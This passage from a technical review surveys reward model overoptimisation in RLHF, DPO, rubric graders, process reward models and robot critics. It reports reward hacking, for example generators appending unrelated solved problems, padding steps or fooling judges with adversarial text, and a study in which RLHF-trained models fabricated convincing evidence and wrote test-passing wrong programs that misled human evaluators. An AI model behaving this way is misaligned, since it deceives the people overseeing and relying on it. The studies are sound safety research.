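Developers can collect new comparisons on the generator's latest answers and train a fresh reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

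gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the example, four rounds covering the same d of 7.4 would raise it from 0.89 to 2.1.

The formula does not change the α term. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to ordinary noise in the scores, and β mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. A new reward model has been trained on the newer answers, but its scores are still noisy.

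The estimate can't hold for large k. Repeating the peak calculation shows that k rounds multiply both the distance to the peak and the gold reward there by k, so a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the improvement of one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the proxy reward model. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a generator with 410 million, and much smaller proxies. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but most variants improved little after the third, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

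Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the generator from the reference model each round was also safer. Generators that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, possibly because they had stopped producing the good answers that a better proxy could reinforce. But with restarts, distance doesn't accumulate over rounds as the formula assumes, and Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how far the generator can improve.

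### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K nats, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The proof treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits then apply.

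The first bound comes from the KL budget. A generator with no information about quality gets the average reward. Moving it by K nats of KL divergence can raise its expected reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, one can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

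Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is achievable by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. The generator then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer it can reach within its KL budget. Replacing 2M with its square root halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows in the same way when the labels are noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

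Square roots of logarithms grow very slowly. With p and σ both at 1, the data limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, the researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted four curves to the peaks of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. They also repeated the test by reweighting the sampled answers according to their scores, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This table gives the share of variation that each curve explained (R²) with noiseless labels:

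| Proxy size and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 4 billion, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With best-of-n, √log M was again the best of the four curves for the 4-billion proxy, with an R² of 0.972.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely separate √log M from log M, which look almost the same over this range. log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels (0.954 against 0.951), but √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

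The good fit is weaker evidence for the theory behind it. In the proof, comparisons give no information about new answers, but the experiment scored only new answers to new prompts, so the proxies succeeded by generalising. The researchers also increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts.

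Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow as log(pM), where M is the amount of data. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data therefore justifies about 0.7 more nats, which for best-of-n, where KL divergence is about log n − 1, means doubling n. But nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives the budget's growth but not its size. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human labels or with a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

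### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO train the generator on the comparisons themselves. They rely on the formula for the optimal generator, which can be rearranged to give the reward that a generator would be optimal for:

implicit reward = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the generator until its implicit rewards predict the labellers' choices, so one network is both the generator and the reward model.

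Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the largest models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

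Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer either formula.

Model size affected overoptimisation here, unlike in the gold-model experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost immediately. Size probably mattered because enlarging the generator in a direct method also enlarges the reward model. Smaller models' implicit rewards also tracked response length more closely. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still declined.

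Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which many different generators can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same as before training. If A and B started out equal, the loss is the same for a generator that gives each of them 50% as for one that gives each 0.5% and gives 99% to the third answer, which no labeller judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

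### Whether benchmarks predict overoptimisation

A quick test that predicted the decline in true quality would spare developers many failed runs. The usual candidate is accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons that a reward model gets right. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size.

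Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested more directly whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a share of the gain from optimising the gold model itself. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. However, optimising proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different patterns of overoptimisation.

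How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the choice of test pairs. Pairs of a top-ranked and a middling answer worked best for PPO, while pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better for best-of-n. This fits the finding in *Chasing the Tail* that errors near the top matter more as optimisation gets stronger.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure overoptimisation with one number:

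γ = area between the gold and proxy curves / area under the gold curve

They plotted both curves against d for best-of-n, using 14 public reward models on maths problems, where correct answers can replace a gold model. γ is zero when the curves coincide, and it measures any gap between them, so a proxy that only overestimates quality can have a high γ even if true quality never falls. γ still predicted PPO results fairly well, with an r² above 0.7.

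Calculating γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested 16 benchmark designs to find one that needed less computation. The design used in RewardBench's maths section, which pairs a human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4, had almost no relation to γ (r² of 0.03 or less). The human solutions were much shorter, which made the two easy for reward models to tell apart. Comparing three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models raised r² to 0.94 for one generator and 0.84 for another. But the designs that correlated most closely with γ weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83.

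A larger study found a similar split between best-of-n sampling and PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on other tasks. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but all the decent reward models did about equally well. Some top scorers did badly when they had been built from a different base model than the generator. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so its results show how high quality peaked but give little evidence about the fall afterwards.

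In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the training signal also depends on how far apart they are, so training is slow when the answers a generator is likely to produce get nearly equal scores. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes it ten times longer. The variance also depends on the generator, so the best reward model for one generator may be a poor choice for another.

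Benchmark scores predict the results of optimisation even less well when tastes differ between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for reward models that adapt to individual users. The best of them had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

### What a gold reward model can't show about people

Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n chose for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, it chose the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a confused answer about tornadoes, at −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, at 0.55. The pothole answer has a higher gold reward than the sponge, but most people wouldn't consider it better. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions, and averaging doesn't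 remove errors that the gold model makes consistently.

Some of those errors pass to the proxy. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to do the same from its labels, and both scores rise as the generator pads its answers. The experiment then understates overoptimisation. It can also overstate overoptimisation if the gold model underrates unfamiliar answers that people would like. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to human labels.

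Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that this imitates a real difficulty, since human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. But a larger network still gives each answer a single score, so its rankings are never circular and don't change when a comparison is repeated. Adding random noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce human mistakes either, because people's mistakes are often biased in the same direction.

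A gold model also can't show the difference between what labellers chose and what they wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on that feedback would have scored this behaviour highly.

People can judge true quality directly, but this takes many votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) compared reward models by human preferences for the finished generators trained with them. This took 12,190 votes for nine reward models, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Tracing a whole curve this way would require new votes at every point along each run.

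## Exploitation of rubric graders, step-by-step scorers and robot critics

The reward models described so far give a whole answer a single score. Other scorers make more explicit judgements. Rubric graders check an answer against a written list of criteria, process reward models score each step of a solution, and robot critics compare camera images with an instruction. Generators can exploit all three, though their weaknesses differ.

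### How a rubric grader scores an answer

A rubric for a medical question might give 3 points for naming the right diagnosis, 2 for advising urgent care and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67.

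A language model grading with a rubric may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. An answer can also meet every criterion and still be bad in a way the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They used GRPO to train the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models from different developers, not used in training, regraded the answers with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

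### Credit given by mistake

To see what the generator was learning from training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

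The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The grader marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, treated something the answer left unsaid as if it had been stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions, which suggests that better graders make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

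The grader's own score never showed when to stop training, because it kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that doesn't require a second grader. They showed the generator the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to write answers that meet the rubric. Within each run, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

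Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in a grader to see which ones a generator would find. The grader added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen trait, such as self-praise or particular words. Generators came to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On one set of instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words, 301 for a particular format and 478 for self-praise. In the first 60 steps, the favoured words had been slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and self-praise had been less common. Training on real success therefore makes some favoured traits more common before the generator starts to exploit them. The evidence for this pattern comes from only six runs.

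These bonuses hurt the generator's performance. On a medical benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unaltered grader and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Graders that reason first

A grader can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with and without this step to imitate the scores of a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Generators trained against the judges that didn't reason overoptimised in the usual way. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't solve the problem.

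Generators trained against reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found adversarial text that also misled the gold judge. One generator built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Reasoning removed the errors that the gold judge could catch, and the generator then exploited errors that several strong judges shared, so the gold score did not reveal the exploitation.

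### What the rubric leaves out

Even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The panel rated the trained generator's answer higher on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but rated the untrained generator's answer higher on 78.4% when it was not. On a seven-point scale, the trained generator's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

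The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about what to avoid, including false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the generator satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change raised the score by about 13.4 points and the second lowered it by less than 0.2. If the generator had failed every avoidance criterion, its score would have dropped by only another 4.3 points and would still have been well above where it started.

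This imbalance is hard to correct because a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be misleading, padded or irrelevant. The answers did grow longer and contain more false claims as training went on, but this evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different weights to test the explanation. Another limitation is that language models judged the answers' quality. Such judges usually favour longer answers, though, so their preference for the shorter answers from before training is fairly convincing.

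The stronger grader did help. It cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects, compared with GPT-4o-mini.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A generator rewarded on the same criteria at every step can settle on a template that satisfies them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

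They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a gold score on separate test questions. With the full rubric, the medical gold score of the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score on the same questions rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then the generator mostly produced repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. The table gives gold scores for the same model with different shares of the criteria removed.

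| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changes the peak, and it reduces the later decline but doesn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the science score still fell by 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would give a better result than using dropout and training to step 600, so dropout is most useful when no gold score is available to find the peak. Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

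Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by adding noise to narrow advantages. One answer might lead its group by 10 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, while the second lead's is about 1.6. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the broadly better answer. They present this as intuition and haven't shown that it is the mechanism.

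The argument fails when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward clear organisation, removing each with a 50% chance eliminates that reward only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit, which improved gold scores further in both subjects and at every model size. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than no intervention, with a late medical score of 27.0%. Each of these results comes from a single run. The gold judge also graded against rubrics, so the experiment mainly measures mistaken credit and could miss faults that no criterion covers.

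### Whether better rubrics solve the problem

The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues had already argued that errors among the highest-ranked outputs do the most damage, so they tried to make rubrics more accurate for those outputs. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added or refined criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The most thorough version repeated the comparison and refinement up to four times with answers from many strong models.

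A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then applied the rubrics during training. On health questions, the generator won 10.8% of comparisons with a stronger model before training, 21.7% after training on the initial rubrics and 34.4% after training on the most thoroughly refined ones. Among strong answers, the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's own preferences 40.3% of the time before refinement and between 47.9% and 49.2% of the time after four rounds. Ties counted as errors, so figures below 50% aren't necessarily worse than guessing. In longer runs, generators trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training.

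These results are compatible with the failures that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues started from a base model that had much to learn, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that already answered questions competently. The first model can learn a great deal from a rubric that lists what to include, but such a rubric can push the second into padding its answers. Refinement also only delayed overoptimisation, so it could still occur in a long enough run.

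Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the finished answers, so that differences in taste between writer and judge would not confuse the comparison. But a fault that GPT-4.1 tends to overlook would then be missing from both the rubric and the verdict. Scores also rose on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, from 0.300 with GPT-4.1's initial rubrics to 0.351 with its most refined ones. That is more independent evidence, although by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, 76% of the weight in HealthBench also goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something.

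Refining rubrics may not correct this imbalance. In the health rubrics, the most common change was to require an explicit statement or justification (16.7% of changes), while only 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates how a generator might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts.

### Scorers of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution in light of the steps before it. Training usually needs a single number, so developers combine the step scores. One scorer from Skywork estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last step's estimate is the overall score. A scorer in the Qwen family looks for the first error, so the lowest step score is the overall score.

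In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator against each scorer on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. The Skywork score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%. The Qwen score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write only one sentence, which announced that it would solve the problem step by step.

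That collapse happens because a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, so adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. An opening remark contains no errors, so it scores close to 1, and each mathematical claim added after it risks a lower score.

With the Skywork scorer, the generator wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed their scores, so the drop isn't just a general effect of rewording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of it.

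AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a generator this small solves almost none of them. Training therefore had few correct solutions to reinforce, and even rewards from an exact checker might have improved the generator little.

### Three ways to exploit the formula

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a larger scorer that writes an explanation of each step, judges the step, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against it with several reward formulas, and the kind of exploitation depended on the formula.

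The simplest reward used only the final verdict. Without rules about format, the generator attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem it could solve, along with the solution. The scorer graded the added solution and gave full marks, and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

A second formula gave partial credit for correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

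This led the generator to split simple operations into many steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. If one step is wrong, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But under GRPO, when all the verdicts in a group agree, even this small difference can push the generator strongly towards longer solutions.

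Under a third formula, the generator did the opposite and learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The formula gave each correct step in an n-step solution a reward of 1/n, subtracted the group's average step reward from each, and added up the results. Without the subtraction, ten correct steps would earn 0.1 each and a single correct step containing the whole solution would earn 1, so the totals would be equal. But if the group's average is 0.05, the ten-step solution loses that amount ten times and ends up with 0.5, while the single-step solution loses it once and ends up with 0.95.

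Rahman and colleagues prevented the first kind of exploitation by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. Under these rules, training on the final verdict raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, while training with an exact checker of final answers raised it to 43.9%. A process reward model can therefore be a very good training signal, at least when the generator can already solve many of the problems and the formula doesn't reward it for how it divides up its work.

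### Robot critics

A robot critic scores an attempt at a task from camera frames and a written instruction. Robometer, for example, takes eight frames and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator recorded which drawer had actually moved.

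Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The effect carried over to a physical robot, where the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

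Two common checks would have missed this. The first is whether the success rate rises, which it did. The second is whether the critic scores successes above failures. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of failures, and successes outscored the other failures about 91% of the time.

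### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the optimal generator, much as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy. When optimisation is weak (β is large), an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most failures accomplished little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though the critic scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes on average.

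When optimisation is strong, the highest scores decide the outcome. To illustrate, keep these averages but suppose that all successes score 0.64, the remaining failures all score 0.18, and half of the wrong-drawer attempts score 0.90 while the other half score 0.32. The formula then gives these shares:

| Outcome | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 23.0% | 33.5% | 1.3% |
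| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 19.1% | 53.1% | 98.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 58.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, replacing other failures. Once few other failures remain, the highest-scoring wrong-drawer attempts replace successes, and the success rate falls as in ordinary overoptimisation. Luo and colleagues saw this second stage in two runs of a simpler setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the arm.

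The formula needs only attempts made before training, so developers can use it to test a critic. They run the untrained robot, label its attempts, score them with the critic, and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. On a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and leave a similar decoy alone. The untrained arm chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy directly replaced stacking the target. In one arrangement, the critic gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that this failure would become more common, and it rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase in two other arrangements, where it fell from 18% to zero.

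The test was right in all nine main studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. The studies covered two simulated tasks, and the test predicted only direction. Full training can also create behaviour that no sample of the untrained robot's attempts would reveal, and someone must think of a failure before they can label it.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned an average score of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, and training raised the rate of that failure only from 14% to 16%. In the stacking arrangement where the decoy failure had become dominant, it disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator that can move objects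 back, but robots trained this way in simulation also opened the wrong drawer less often on real hardware, in 10.8% of trials.

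## When exploitation departs from what people prefer

In most of the experiments so far, the final judge of quality was another model, an exact checker or a simulator. When people are the judges, the result depends on when researchers ask them and how much the judges know at the time. People can like an answer at first and reject it later, or keep liking one that is false.

### Four standards

"True preference" can mean at least four things:

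- the quick verdict of a rater with a minute or two to spare
- the same person's judgement with enough time and evidence
- the user's later satisfaction or welfare
- factual correctness

Suppose a user owes £10,000 on a loan with 20% annual interest, added monthly, and plans to repay £200 a month. She tells an assistant that she will be out of debt in 50 months, and it agrees and praises her discipline. Repaying the loan will actually take about nine years, and after 50 months she will still owe about £7,400.

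A rater in a hurry divides 10,000 by 200, gets 50 and approves the answer. With ten minutes and a loan calculator, the same rater notices that the answer ignores interest and rejects it. The user's satisfaction also depends on when she is asked. She is pleased on the day and probably still pleased a year later, but not in the fifty-first month, when she still owes money. If an inheritance pays off the loan in the second year, she may never discover the mistake and always remember the answer fondly. The answer is wrong in all these cases, but correctness is an incomplete standard too, since a curt reply and a kind one can give the same right figure, and the user may reasonably prefer the kind one.

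Reward models are trained mostly on people's quick verdicts. People will notice if a reward model mispredicts these verdicts when they see the outputs, but if the verdicts themselves depart from the other three standards, asking more people for quick verdicts will produce the same mistake.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Reward models' errors in predicting people's verdicts explain a result from 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarising models against an early version of their reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. They asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with ones that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers judged the models' summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their preference for these summaries fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went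 with worse summaries.

The generator had moved away even from the labellers' judgments, which the reward model was meant to predict. A summary is also easy to judge immediately, because the labeller can read it alongside the post and its quality doesn't depend much on later events.

In tests of a later reward model, labellers made small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was much better at detecting changes of meaning, and in 97.2% of cases it scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped.

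The learned reward model was still a better target than the automatic measure it replaced, ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. When the researchers used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training language models can lead people to approve of wrong answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve hard problems.

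For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise.

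For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and had people judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
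|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first column, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, so they hadn't become careless. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

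The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but tended to pass the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed every evaluator's test but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% and was easier to catch.

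As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The misleading behaviour therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour, so nobody could have read one in three minutes. The correct answers came from people with no time limit. The experiment therefore measures how much hurried judgments can differ from careful ones, and it doesn't show that the trained models would have fooled careful readers. The models were also small by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer models.

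### Ratings before and after the consequences

Even a careful rater can't know how a response will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with assistants that helped shoppers choose among three products. Only the assistant could see the products' features. A larger language model played the shopper and supplied the training feedback. One assistant learned from feedback given at the end of the conversation, and the other from feedback given after the simulated shopper had made a decision and found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

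Two hundred people then tried the assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the service from 1 to 5, first after deciding what to buy and again after learning the outcome. The researchers also calculated each choice's true utility: −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

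| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice | 3.74 | 3.69 |
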